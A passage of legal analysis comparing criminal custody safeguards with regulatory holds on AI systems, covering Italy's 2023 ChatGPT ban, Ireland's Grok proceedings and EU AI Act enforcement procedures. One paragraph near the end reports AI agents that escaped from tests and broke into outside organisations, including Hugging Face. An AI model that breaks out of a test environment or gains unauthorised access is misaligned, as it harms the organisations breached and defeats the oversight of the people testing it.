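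Since 2012, Czech law has made it harder for a substitute judge to hear a person arrested on a warrant. This is allowed only if unforeseeable circumstances keep the police from reaching the competent court and they would otherwise have to release the person. epravo.cz's *Co je nového v trestním řádu od 1.1.2012* gives a natural disaster as an example and says that the statute doesn't define such circumstances. The stricter rule reduces the chance that the police can pick a friendlier judge, but it would be awkward for an AI law that sent every hold to one specialist court.

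### When a prosecutor challenges a release

A judge's order to release someone protects them less if the authority can suspend it by appealing. The Czech Constitutional Court's *Pl. ÚS 6/10* (2010) concerned a defendant whom a regional court in Pilsen had acquitted. The regional court ordered his release from pre-trial detention on 7 December 2009. The prosecutor challenged both the acquittal and the release, and 15 days later the High Court in Prague overturned the release and kept him in detention.

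Under Section 74 of the Code, a prosecutor could suspend a defendant's release after an acquittal by filing a complaint against the release and appealing against the acquittal. The Constitutional Court struck down the provision, describing it as in principle an "entitlement of a public prosecutor to reverse a decision of a court", even if only until a higher court ruled.

The Court relied on what it called the doctrine of accentuated reasons, which comes from the European Court of Human Rights. A justified suspicion may be enough to detain someone at first, but the longer the detention lasts, the stronger the further reasons for it must be. An acquittal removes those reasons or reduces them to a minimum. The Court did not accept the possibility that the prosecutor might win the appeal as a reason to keep an acquitted person in detention.

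After the judgment, the authorities must release an acquitted defendant immediately. The Court accepted that the formalities take some time, but noted that the European Court had found a delay of about ten hours too long in an Italian case.

*Pl. ÚS 6/10* covers only releases that follow an acquittal. A prosecutor's complaint can still suspend other releases from pre-trial detention, though a prosecutor who is in the courtroom when the judge announces the release has to complain on the spot to have that effect. The two kinds of release differ because an acquittal means that a court has heard the whole case and found the charge unproven, whereas a release during the investigation may only mean that the risk of flight has fallen. A judge's decision to lift an AI hold after three days would be closer to a release during the investigation, so the ruling doesn't settle whether a regulator's appeal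 should keep the system offline.

### Trying milder measures first

Czech courts must also ask whether a less severe measure than detention would be enough. The Constitutional Court (Ústavní soud) applied this rule strictly in *I. ÚS 404/25*, a 2025 case about a man on trial for selling forged paintings as originals. He had repeatedly missed hearings, citing his health. The trial court had the police follow him and concluded that he was exaggerating his health problems. When he missed another hearing on 19 December 2023, the trial court ordered his detention the same day.

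The Ústavní soud found the detention unconstitutional because delaying a trial is not in itself a ground for detention, and the trial court should at least have tried having the police bring the defendant to the hearing. The Supreme Court had defended the trial court for not trying this, arguing that the police could not have fetched a man as ill as he claimed to be. But the courts had detained him because they believed he was not that ill, and the police had brought him to court on the day of the detention order. Detention would have been possible if he had resisted being fetched or if the police had needed to fetch him repeatedly.

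A judge reviewing an AI hold could likewise ask whether the regulator had tried a usage cap, or switching off one function, before it shut down the whole system. But people might die if a milder measure fails to contain a dangerous model, whereas a failed attempt to bring a defendant to court only postpones a hearing. In urgent cases, it seems more suitable to require the regulator to explain why milder measures would not work than to require it to try them.

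The Constitutional Court has held that courts violate the accused's rights if they do not properly consider replacing a long detention with alternatives, as Šedová (2026) reports in *Constitutional Court*. In another ruling, reproduced in epravo.cz's *Vazba*, the Court repeated that the threat of a heavy sentence does not by itself justify detention for risk of flight. The equivalent mistake in an AI case would be to keep a model offline because the imagined disaster is enormous, without evidence that this model is likely to cause it.

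### Replacing detention before the time runs out

Milder measures can also prolong the state's control over someone it can no longer detain. *III. ÚS 1480/26*, which the Ústavní soud decided on 1 July 2026, concerned a man accused of subsidy fraud and bribery. He could be detained for at most one year during the investigation, until 24 February 2026. About a month before that date, a district court released him but placed him under a probation officer's supervision, required him to be at home at set times and banned him from travelling abroad. He argued that the authorities were evading the one-year limit.

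The Court disagreed. Courts may order substitute measures only before the maximum detention period runs out, because after that they must release the person. In an earlier case, the Court had treated a switch to milder measures one day before the end of the period as an evasion of the limit. It saw nothing illegitimate in a switch a month before the end, and pointed out that, by the man's argument, keeping him in detention for another month would have been more lawful.

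Since January 2026, section 73aa of the Code has limited substitute measures, which are milder than detention, to one and a half times the period allowed for detention. The majority held that the two periods run separately, so time in detention does not reduce the time available for substitute measures. Judge Milan Hulmák agreed with the outcome but thought that time in detention should reduce it, and that the Court did not need to decide the point in this case.

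An AI regulator could make the same switch by replacing a full shutdown with a usage cap shortly before the hold was due to end. Under the majority's approach, the cap would have its own time limit, while under Hulmák's, the days offline would count toward that limit. Hulmák's approach protects the developer better against successive holds, but it could discourage a regulator from easing a shutdown early.

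A smaller failure in the case was that the district court kept the man's passport for 13 days when no valid travel ban existed. A higher court had overturned the first set of restrictions on 5 March, and the district court did not impose new ones until 18 March. The Ústavní soud held that the district court should have returned the passport without waiting for a request, and that the days without it count towards the limit on substitute measures. The limit therefore depends on how long someone is actually restricted, whatever the paperwork records. Counted this way, a hold on an AI model would last until users could reach the model again, even if the judge had lifted the order days before.

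## Two data protection cases: Italy's ChatGPT order and Ireland's action over Grok

In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority took ChatGPT offline across the country with an order signed by one official. In August 2024 Ireland's authority instead asked a court to stop the social network X from training its chatbot Grok on Europeans' posts. Both authorities enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, so they could act on how a company handled people's data but not on whether its AI was dangerous in other ways.

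### Italy stops ChatGPT

The Italian authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (Garante), opened its investigation after news reports of a bug in ChatGPT on 20 March 2023, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). Ten days later its president ordered OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy while the investigation continued. An English translation of the order by Garante Privacy (2023) lists the alleged violations:

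- OpenAI did not tell users, or other people whose data it had collected, what it did with the data.
- It had no proper legal basis for using personal data to train its algorithms.
- ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people.
- OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its own terms required them to be at least 13.

The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, and disobeying it could lead to fines and criminal penalties. It restricted the use of data and did not mention blocking the website. But ChatGPT cannot answer people without processing what they type, so OpenAI blocked users in Italy, as the European Audiovisual Observatory records.

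### A board in place of a judge

The Garante is a board of four members elected by parliament, and it normally decides by majority vote. Its internal rules, published in Italy's official journal (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2000), let the president act alone when a matter is too urgent for the board to meet in time. The board must then ratify the measure at its first available meeting, which the president must convene within 30 days. If the board does not ratify it, the measure loses its effect from the moment the president adopted it. This procedure has a fixed deadline, automatic review and a rule for what happens if nobody confirms the order, but it does not involve a judge.

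The board has some of the qualities that the European Court of Human Rights requires of a judge who reviews an arrest. It could end the order, and its members heard OpenAI's managers by video on 5 April, three days before they ratified the order. But the board is part of the authority that issued the order, and the president sits on the board. Under the published rules, three members including the president are enough for a valid meeting, so at a meeting of three, a president who votes for the order needs only one other vote to have it ratified.

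On 11 April, when the board set the terms for ending the suspension, the president who had signed the original order was also the rapporteur, the member who presents the case to the others. A judge would have reviewed the case without having signed that order.

Critics questioned whether the matter was urgent enough to bypass the board. In a mailing-list exchange preserved in a message by Benedetto (2023), Carlo Blengino objected that the order gave no reasons for such extraordinary urgency. ChatGPT had been public for four months, and the alleged violations dated from its launch. The rules also allowed the board to meet by video and, in urgent cases, to convene immediately, so its four members could probably have met on 30 March. If the rules had required the president to explain in writing why the board could not meet, the board could have checked that explanation when asked to ratify the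 order.

The drafters of the same rules limited what one person could decide. The president could not impose a fine alone, even in urgent cases, and some bans under an earlier data protection law also had to involve the board from the start. Yet a month without a service can cost a company more than a fine, and its users bear part of the loss.

Making an unratified order void from the start is harsher on the authority than simply ending it, because a developer that had obeyed for 30 days might then seek compensation for the whole month. Ratification leaves the first days of the order valid, unlike a German judge's approval of a detention. Neither outcome gives users back the days they have lost, so the length of the deadline still matters. Il Foglio (2023) reported at the time that the board had a month to confirm the order. If the board had used the whole month, ChatGPT would have been offline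 for about ten times the Czech maximum of 72 hours before anyone but the president had approved the order.

### Twenty-nine days to the service's return

The board acted sooner than it had to. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) gives most of the dates:

- **30 March:** the president issued the order.
- **3 April:** OpenAI offered by email to meet the Garante.
- **5 April:** the board and OpenAI's managers met by video.
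- **6 and 7 April:** OpenAI wrote that it was willing to cooperate and asked the Garante to lift the order.
- **8 April:** the board ratified the order.
- **11 April:** the board set nine conditions and agreed to suspend the order once OpenAI had met seven of them.
- **28 April:** ChatGPT became available in Italy again, two days before the deadline for those seven conditions.

To meet the regulator's conditions, OpenAI had to publish a notice explaining how it used personal data in training, and show it to users before they signed up. It had to give people in Italy ways to object to this use and to have false information about them corrected or, if that was technically impossible, deleted. It could no longer cite its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and had to rely on their consent or its "legitimate interest" instead. It also had to ask all Italian users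 for their age when they first returned to ChatGPT.

The remaining conditions had later deadlines. OpenAI had to run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May. It also had to submit a plan for proper age verification by 31 May and start carrying it out by 30 September.

The age check is hard to reconcile with the urgency of the ban. The order cited unsuitable answers given to children under 13, but the check that allowed ChatGPT to return relied on the age users typed in, so a ten-year-old could enter a false one. If that check was enough to end the suspension, the Garante could perhaps have demanded it on 30 March and left the service running. A judge applying the Czech rule on milder measures would have asked why it did not. The Garante's best answer is probably that OpenAI might not have acted so fast without the ban.

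Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) gives that answer some support. Though critical of Europe's enforcement record, it credits the ban with rapid, concrete changes to a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and argues that OpenAI made them because a regulator forced it to. But using a hold as leverage is different from using it to stop a danger. A hold used as leverage lasts until the company gives in, and a company that wants its service back has a reason to accept even demands that a court might have rejected.

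### The appeal that OpenAI did not need

OpenAI could have challenged the order in an ordinary Italian court. As a foreign company it had 60 days, until about 29 May, and ChatGPT was back a month before that. The Tribunale di Roma's later judgment on OpenAI's fine (2026) recounts the dispute and mentions no challenge to the order. Going by that account, no judge ever considered whether the evidence justified the order or whether the president should have waited for the board.

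The litigation over the fine suggests how fast an appeal against the ban might have moved. On 12 February 2025 a judge in Rome scheduled a hearing on OpenAI's request to suspend the fine. The hearing took place on 19 March, and the ruling came on 21 March, 37 days after the scheduling order. At that pace, a lawsuit filed on the day of the ban would have produced an interim ruling in early May, after the service had resumed. A judge might have moved faster for a service that was offline than for an unpaid fine, but this was not guaranteed.

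### What the suspension cost

Because the ban began suddenly and applied to only one country, economists could compare Italy with its neighbours. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, collected data on the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy and other European countries. They used a difference-in-differences method, which measured how much Italian output changed after the ban and subtracted the change in the other countries over the same period. If the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, the ban caused the remaining difference.

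Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days after the ban and then recovered, according to a study dated 20 April. ChatGPT was still unavailable on that date, so its return cannot explain the recovery.

Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked for signs that people were bypassing the block, using daily figures for Google searches and for Tor, a network that hides where a user is connecting from. They compared Italy with a "synthetic" Italy, a weighted mix of other countries meant to show what would have happened without the ban. Use of tools for bypassing censorship was significantly higher in the real Italy. Kreitmeir and Raschky conclude that users adapted quickly, but that the effort of adapting briefly disrupted their work.

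A 50% fall in output is surprisingly large for the loss of a product that was four months old. The figure averages all the Italian developers in the sample, including any who never used ChatGPT. If half of them had used it and the rest had carried on as before, the users' output would have had to drop to zero to produce that figure. Some developers may have lost hours looking for a way round the block, and some of the fall may be chance, since two days is a short period.

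*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a later study of the same ban, lists reasons to expect no effect on developers. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, still worked in Italy and gave more accurate results for code than ChatGPT. Guides to bypassing the block also appeared online immediately. The study measures only the loss of ChatGPT, so a regulator cannot use it to predict what would happen if every such tool went offline together. As its title suggests, the effect may also have varied between developers, which an overall average would hide.

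Bypassing the block can also make the measured harm too small. *Beyond Code* (2025) found that Google searches for "VPN" rose in Italy during the ban and fell back to their earlier level when it ended. A VPN, or virtual private network, can make a user in Milan appear to be in another country. Developers who used one still count as Italian in the data, although they had not lost ChatGPT. If the ban cut output by 50% for developers who lost access, and 40% of developers bypassed it completely, the study would find an average fall of only 30%.

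Output may therefore have recovered largely because many of the people covered by the ban got around it. This weakened the order, because OpenAI went on processing the data of Italians who connected through another country. An assessment that treats the lost output as small for this reason should also treat the order's benefits as smaller. A VPN would not have restored access if OpenAI had switched ChatGPT off everywhere.

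Most of the measured loss also fell in the first two business days. A judge with 72 hours to rule could have acted too late to prevent it, and the Garante's board ratified the order only after nine days. A short deadline protects users best when the harm from losing a system grows with time, as it might for a hospital that can manage without the system for a day but not for a week. When the harm comes mostly from the sudden stop, a few hours' warning may help more than a faster ruling, if the danger allows that delay.

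### The fine and the question of who could impose it

The Garante finished its investigation 19 months after the ban. It decided on 2 November 2024 to fine OpenAI €15 million, though *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance* (Chiara, 2025) dates the fine to 20 December. According to the Tribunale di Roma, the violations included the lack of a legal basis for training, poor information for users, missing age checks and the failure to report the data breach of 20 March. The Garante also found that OpenAI had not run the information campaign, one of the nine conditions from April 2023. The suspension could end without the campaign, so the service was already back when OpenAI missed the campaign deadline.

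The court suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI provided a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 it annulled the whole decision without examining any of the violations, because the Garante no longer had the power to decide the case.

Under the GDPR's "one-stop-shop" rule, a company that operates across the EU from a base in one member state deals mainly with that state's data protection authority, known as its lead authority. OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the ban, but the Irish authority did not formally recognise it as OpenAI's EU base until 15 February 2024. Until then, OpenAI had no lead authority, and each national authority could act within its own territory. The Garante opened the formal proceedings that led to the fine three weeks before Ireland's recognition, but issued the fine nine months after it.

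The Garante had sent only the continuing violations to Ireland, and argued that it could still punish those that had ended before February 2024. The court disagreed, relying on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the lead authority if the company acquires an EU base before the final decision. The opinion describes this situation as arising "mainly" in continuing violations, and the court inferred that it can also arise in finished ones. The court also reasoned that an authority's power should not depend on how a violation is classified, because a court would then have to examine the merits before it knew which authority could decide them.

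Lawyers disagree about whether the Irish authority will take over the allegations. *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, expects that it will. *Establish, Then Escape?*, a commentary on the judgment, doubts that it can, because a lead authority's power comes from the company's base in its country, and the conduct ended before OpenAI had a recognised one. If that is right, nobody can punish what OpenAI did when it launched ChatGPT, and the commentary suggests that the EU's Court of Justice may have to settle the point.

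The judgment shows that the regulator that imposes a hold may lose jurisdiction over the case before anyone reaches a final decision. It does not cast doubt on the Garante's power to issue the ban in 2023, when OpenAI had no lead authority. A law on provisional holds would need a rule for a change of regulator. For example, the hold could pass to the new regulator with its original deadline unchanged.

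### The three-month limit in Article 66

Even when a company has a lead authority, other national authorities can still act in an emergency. Article 66 of the GDPR lets a national authority skip the usual cooperation if it sees an urgent need to protect people's rights. The authority may adopt provisional measures at once, but only for its own territory and for a stated period of up to three months. It must promptly send the measures and its reasons to the other authorities concerned, the European Data Protection Board and the European Commission.

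An authority that urgently wants final measures can ask the Board for an opinion or a binding decision, which the Board must adopt within two weeks by simple majority. Otherwise, the provisional measures end on the date the authority set. The article has no express rule on whether the authority may then issue the same measures again.

This gives the company a fixed end date but no early hearing before a judge. A service could stay offline for three months on a regulator's decision alone, and if the case goes further, a body made up of regulators hears it. A national court reviews the decision only if someone applies for it, as happened in Italy.

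The three-month limit did not apply to the ChatGPT order. The Garante used its ordinary power under Article 58 to restrict data processing, because there was no lead authority to bypass. Its order had no end date and could have remained in force until the investigation closed in November 2024. The limit therefore protects companies with an EU base more than those without one, although an outage is no less disruptive for a foreign company's users.

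The Garante issued another urgent order in January 2025, against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, and the Cross-Border Data Forum described it as still in force about 14 months later, in March 2026. OpenAI negotiated from the first week and had its service back in 29 days. According to the Forum, DeepSeek failed to engage with the GDPR's requirements and so remains effectively excluded from the Italian market. A regulator can reasonably keep a service offline if its owner will not answer questions, but automatic review would have brought the order before a judge whatever DeepSeek did.

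### Ireland asks the High Court

The Grok case began in August 2024, when Ireland's Data Protection Commission, the lead authority for X, applied to the High Court under section 134 of Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018. That section lets the Commission ask the court to suspend, restrict or prohibit data processing when there is an urgent need to protect people's rights. The Commission objected to X's use of European users' public posts to train Grok, a chatbot developed by X's sister company xAI. The Cross-Border Data Forum says this was the first time any lead authority had used such powers against AI.

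On 8 August, within days of the application and before a judge had to decide, X undertook to suspend the processing. In September it agreed to make the suspension permanent, which ended the proceedings. Going to court first produced a result about as quickly as the Garante's board ratified its order, and it gave X access to a judge from the start. If X had fought the application, the case might have taken much longer, and X could have continued the processing until the court ordered it to stop. Some American proposals of 2026 would make AI regulators accept the same risk of delay.

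The Irish case concerned training data, and Europeans could use Grok throughout. Pausing the use of some posts for a few weeks would have delayed X's work on the model but taken nothing away from its users. Waiting for a judge could have done lasting harm, because a company cannot easily remove the influence of particular posts once it has trained a model on them, and this was a good argument for an order that took effect at once. In Italy, an immediate order cut off every user over practices that were already four months old, so the argument for asking a judge first was stronger there. The two countries' procedures were nearly the reverse of what these consequences would suggest.

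In June 2024 the Irish Commission also paused AI training without issuing an order or going to court, by persuading Meta to postpone training its language models on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram in Europe. The pause lasted nearly a year, during which the Commission obtained an opinion from the European Data Protection Board on how the GDPR applies to AI models. Before it began training in May 2025, Meta added clearer notices, an easier way to object and technical measures to remove identifying details. An agreement like this can be flexible and cheap, but it has no deadline and produces no decision that anyone can appeal. There was also no hearing for people who wanted the training to go ahead or to be stopped for good.

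## The EU AI Act: provisional measures that stand if nobody objects

Unlike the data protection authorities in Italy and Ireland, the authorities that enforce the EU AI Act can act on the risks an AI system poses to health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act divides enforcement between national market surveillance authorities and the European Commission. Neither has to go to a judge before or after taking a system off the market.

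### How a national authority bans a system

Article 79 of the EU AI Act sets out the national procedure, which has applied since 2 August 2026:

1. An authority that has "sufficient reason" to think a system presents a risk evaluates whether the system complies with the Act.
2. If it finds a breach, it tells the operator (the developer, or a company that sells or uses the system) to correct the fault, withdraw the system or recall it. The authority sets the deadline, which may not exceed 15 working days.
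3. If the operator does not do enough in that time, the authority must take provisional measures. It can prohibit or restrict the system on its national market, withdraw it or recall it.
4. The authority notifies the Commission and the other member states without undue delay. The notice must describe the alleged breach, the risk, the duration of the measure and the operator's arguments.
5. The Commission and the other states' authorities then have three months to object, or 30 days if the alleged breach concerns a practice that the Act prohibits outright.

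A provisional ban under Article 79 comes near the end of an investigation, unlike an arrest, which comes near the start. By then the authority has evaluated the system, found a breach and given the operator a chance to fix it. The ban is provisional mainly because the rest of the EU has not yet had time to object. An authority in a hurry can give the operator less than 15 working days to fix the breach, but it cannot skip the evaluation. Article 79 has no emergency procedure, but the EU's general market surveillance rules provide separate powers to act against products that present a serious risk.

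For now, authorities also have few breaches to find, because the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems do not yet apply. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, Regulation 2026/1744, as the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains. The agreed text, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), does not change the wording of Article 79. It postpones the main high-risk requirements until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in sensitive areas such as biometrics, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, an authority would mostly have to rely on the Act's prohibitions and transparency rules.

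### What silence does

Suppose an authority finds a breach on Monday 1 March 2027 and gives the developer the full 15 working days, until 22 March. The developer does too little, so the authority bans the system on 23 March and notifies the other states the same day. If nobody objects by 23 June, the Act deems the ban "justified". By then, the system has been off the national market for three months, and no judge has examined the ban unless the developer went to court.

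Under Article 79, if nobody objects to one country's provisional ban in time, the other market surveillance authorities must ensure appropriate restrictions on their own markets, such as withdrawing the system. One country's decision can therefore spread across the EU even if nobody outside that country has examined the evidence. In Czech custody law, by contrast, a judge's failure to decide in time is a ground for releasing the suspect.

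In custody law, a shorter limit helps the suspect because the judge must decide sooner. The Act's 30-day limit for prohibited practices, however, leaves the developer worse off, because other authorities have less time to object before the ban counts as justified. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 5*, the prohibitions expanded on 2 December 2026 to include certain systems that generate intimate images of real people without their consent. A ban on one of these systems would count as justified if nobody objected within 30 days.

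The rule saves up to 26 other authorities from repeating the same tests, which makes sense when the fault is obvious. But a lack of objections does not always mean that the other authorities agree. The preamble to the Digital Omnibus cites delays in setting up national authorities as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. An authority still recruiting technical staff is unlikely to check another country's ban within three months.

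Neither the developer nor its customers can stop the deadline from running by objecting. The developer's arguments reach the other states only through the notice written by the authority that imposed the ban.

The European Commission's *Article 81* page summarises what happens if another state's authority or the Commission objects. The Commission consults the operator and the authority that imposed the measure, then decides whether the measure is justified. If it is, all member states must restrict the system. If it is not, the first state must withdraw the measure. If the fault lies in the technical standards that the developer followed, the Commission must also deal with the standards.

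Article 81 gives the Commission six months from the original notice to decide, or 60 days for prohibited practices. It does not suspend the ban in the meantime. An unjustified ban could therefore last six months even if another country objected in the first week.

### The AI Office and the best-known chatbots

The Digital Omnibus moved supervision of many of the most widely used AI systems from national authorities to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. The AI Office has had sole authority over these systems since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*. It supervises a system if the same company, or group of companies, developed both the system and the general-purpose model underneath it. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can perform many different tasks.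 The AI Office also supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines.

OpenAI's chatbot therefore falls under the AI Office, but a hiring tool that another company builds on an OpenAI model stays with the national authorities. They also keep some systems that companies build on their own models, including those used in critical infrastructure or the courts.

If Italy wanted to ban ChatGPT under the AI Act today, its market surveillance authority would have to ask the AI Office to act. The AI Office would have up to four months to say whether it intended to do so. Italy's data protection authority could still use its own powers under the GDPR, which the AI Act leaves intact.

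The AI Office has the powers of a national market surveillance authority, and must notify a country's authority before it restricts a system there. The amendments did not adapt the objection procedure in Articles 79 and 81 to this arrangement. If the AI Office used that procedure and a member state objected, the Commission might have to judge a measure taken by its own office.

Under the amended Act, officials never need a judge's permission to take a developer's chatbot off the market, but the AI Office needs it to inspect a company's premises if national law requires judicial authorisation for the search. The judge must promptly check that the inspection is neither arbitrary nor excessive, and may ask why the AI Office suspects a breach. The judge may not decide whether the inspection is necessary or demand the AI Office's file.

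The Commission is preparing a separate regulation on how the AI Office conducts these cases. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) broadly supports the draft's rules on access to evidence. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, also wants equal treatment on time limits and better protection for outsiders who give the Commission information.

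### Emergency orders against general-purpose models

The Commission also has power over general-purpose models, whatever product they run in. Under Article 93, it may request that a developer comply with the Act, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may discuss the problem with the developer first, and can make the developer's promises binding.

The Digital Omnibus did not reword Article 93, which the Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026. A developer that refuses a request under the article risks a fine. According to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*, fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

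The nearest EU equivalent to a provisional hold on a model is in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July. Under its Article 5(3), the Commission may order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, and may prevent a developer from making a model available. It needs three things:

- the matter is urgent;
- there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects;
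- the developer appears, at first sight, to have infringed the Act.

The last condition resembles the reasonable suspicion that police need for an arrest, and the Commission can meet it long before it has proved an infringement. It also means that danger alone does not justify an order. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce systemic risks, so a dangerous model will often be evidence of an infringement. But if a model developed a fault that no reasonable assessment would have found, the Commission might face a serious emergency without a legal basis for an order.

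The regulation sets no maximum length for interim measures, whereas the GDPR limits urgent measures to three months. The regulation also does not require a judge to confirm interim measures, and it sets no date for reviewing them.

Most of the developer's procedural rights come later, when the Commission is considering a fine. The Commission must then send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The developer gets access to the Commission's file only after receiving those findings. Only outside lawyers and technical experts may see the unredacted documents, and the Commission can withhold some of them in exceptional cases.

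A model could therefore be offline for weeks before its developer had any right under this regulation to see the evidence. In Germany, by contrast, a judge tells an arrested suspect the incriminating circumstances by the end of the day after the arrest. The developer could argue that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights entitles it to see its file earlier, but it might have to go to court to do so.

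A developer could also question the order's legal basis. The Commission adopted the regulation under two articles of the AI Act that let it set detailed procedures for evaluations and fines. The developer might object that a power to take models off the market is more than a procedural detail, and that only the EU's legislature could create it. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict models, and that the new provision only sets out how it will do so in an emergency.

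### Criticism from the Future of Life Institute

The Commission published a draft of this regulation in March 2026. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) is the Future of Life Institute's response. The institute strongly supported interim measures because a faulty model can quickly harm the many companies and users that depend on it. It asked for two changes to broaden the power.

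It first recommended that the regulation state expressly that interim measures can apply to models already on the market. The draft mentioned preventing a model "from being made available", which a developer might read as covering only new releases. The final text keeps that phrase without the clarification. The word "including" before it suggests that other measures are possible, so the Commission could probably still suspend a deployed model.

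The institute also called it arbitrary to bar the Commission from ordering interim measures after proceedings open, and wanted that restriction removed. Investigations of complex models take a long time, and a serious danger may emerge during one. The Commission kept the restriction, which could encourage it to delay opening a case so that it can still issue an emergency order. The final text is also unclear about whether an existing order continues once proceedings begin.

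Uuk's feedback contains seven recommendations, none of which would add an end date or a judge. One would help people affected by a hold by letting civil society groups and affected companies submit evidence during proceedings. The final regulation has no such general right. A company that builds products on a model and has complained about the developer may comment before the Commission closes the case, but that is of little use to a customer who wants access restored quickly.

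### The expected cases against OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's first enforcement cases may concern AI agents that escaped from tests: the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model that gained access to three outside organisations. Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that the AI Office had sent both developers formal requests for information. According to the Euronews report she cites, the developers had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient.

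*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a 4 December Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. By that account, the Commission has not ordered interim measures against OpenAI or Anthropic.

Lawyers doubt that the AI Act covers these incidents, because both happened during testing and the Act exempts research. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. The wording of Article 5(3) suggests that once the Commission opens proceedings, it can no longer order interim measures over the same conduct. It would have to issue any emergency order before opening proceedings, or rely on a request under Article 93.

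### Asking a court to lift a measure

A judge reviews any of these measures only if someone applies for it. A developer that objects to a national ban has to sue in that country's courts. Article 18 of the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, which the AI Act applies to these bans, requires the authority to state its exact grounds and explain how the developer can challenge the measure. The authority must also normally give the developer at least ten working days to comment before it acts.

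If the matter is too urgent to hear the developer before issuing the order, the authority must do so as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review its own decision. This is a form of automatic review, but it is done within the authority that issued the order, as in Italy when the Garante's board ratified its president's decision.

Only the EU courts can annul a decision of the Commission or its AI Office. The developer normally has two months to challenge the decision in the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts. Under Article 278 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the challenge does not suspend the decision. The model stays offline during the case unless the developer also obtains interim relief from the court.

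To get the decision suspended, the developer must show that it has a serious argument that the decision is unlawful, and that it would suffer serious and irreparable harm if it had to wait for the final judgment. The court then weighs the developer's interests against the public interest in keeping the decision in force. A large company would find it difficult to show irreparable harm, because EU judges usually regard financial loss as reparable through later compensation unless it threatens the company's survival. A start-up with one product might succeed, but a developer with billions in revenue probably would not, even if the Commission had made a mistake.

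The harm must also be the applicant's own. If a hospital lost access to a model, the court would consider that harm only when weighing the competing interests. The hospital could try to sue on its own behalf, but it would normally have to prove that the decision concerned it directly and individually, which is hard for one customer among thousands.

The president of the General Court can issue a temporary order within days, even before hearing the other side, but ordinary rulings on interim relief take longer. On 8 March 2022, the broadcaster RT France asked the court to suspend an EU ban on its broadcasts. The president refused on 30 March, 22 days later, which is about seven times the Czech maximum for holding a suspect. In 2004, Microsoft waited almost six months for a ruling on a Commission order about its Windows software, although the Commission had agreed not to enforce the order in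 the meantime.

Even a faster ruling would differ from a custody hearing, where the state must justify the detention and a suspect should go free if the evidence is unclear. A developer seeking interim relief has to justify ending the measure, so the model stays offline if the evidence is unclear.

### Hours-based limits on the police

The deadlines that the AI Act sets in hours protect people from police use of AI. Under Article 5(3), police normally need authorisation before they use live face recognition in a public place. In an emergency, they can start first and request authorisation within 24 hours. According to *Recital 35* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), they must explain why they could not ask earlier and limit the use to the absolute minimum. A judge, or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding, decides whether to authorise the use.

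If the request is refused, the police must stop at once and delete the data they collected and the results. Deletion can undo part of the intrusion. But the 24-hour deadline applies only to the police, and the Act sets no deadline for the decision, so an urgent search could continue until the decision is made, just as German police can keep a seized computer while they wait for a court.

Article 26(10) covers later searches, such as when police look for a particular suspect's face in recorded footage. Police must request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours, and a refusal again means they must stop the search and delete the personal data. The rule does not apply to the first identification of a possible suspect based on objective facts linked to the offence. The Digital Omnibus kept this wording but postponed the rule, along with the other high-risk rules, until 2 December 2027.

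The EU therefore requires automatic review when police use AI to search for a person, but not when an authority takes an AI system away from its users. Secrecy may explain some of the difference, as it may for urgent surveillance in Germany. The judge's task is also easier in the police case. Judges are used to deciding questions such as whether the police have good reason to search a railway station for a kidnapped child, and can do so in a few hours. Establishing whether a model is dangerous may take far longer, and Uuk asked the Commission to allow more time for evaluating the riskiest models. A judge with only hours to decide would have to rely on the evidence available so far, as custody judges do, and leave the full evaluation for later.

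## The American order that took two Claude models offline in June 2026

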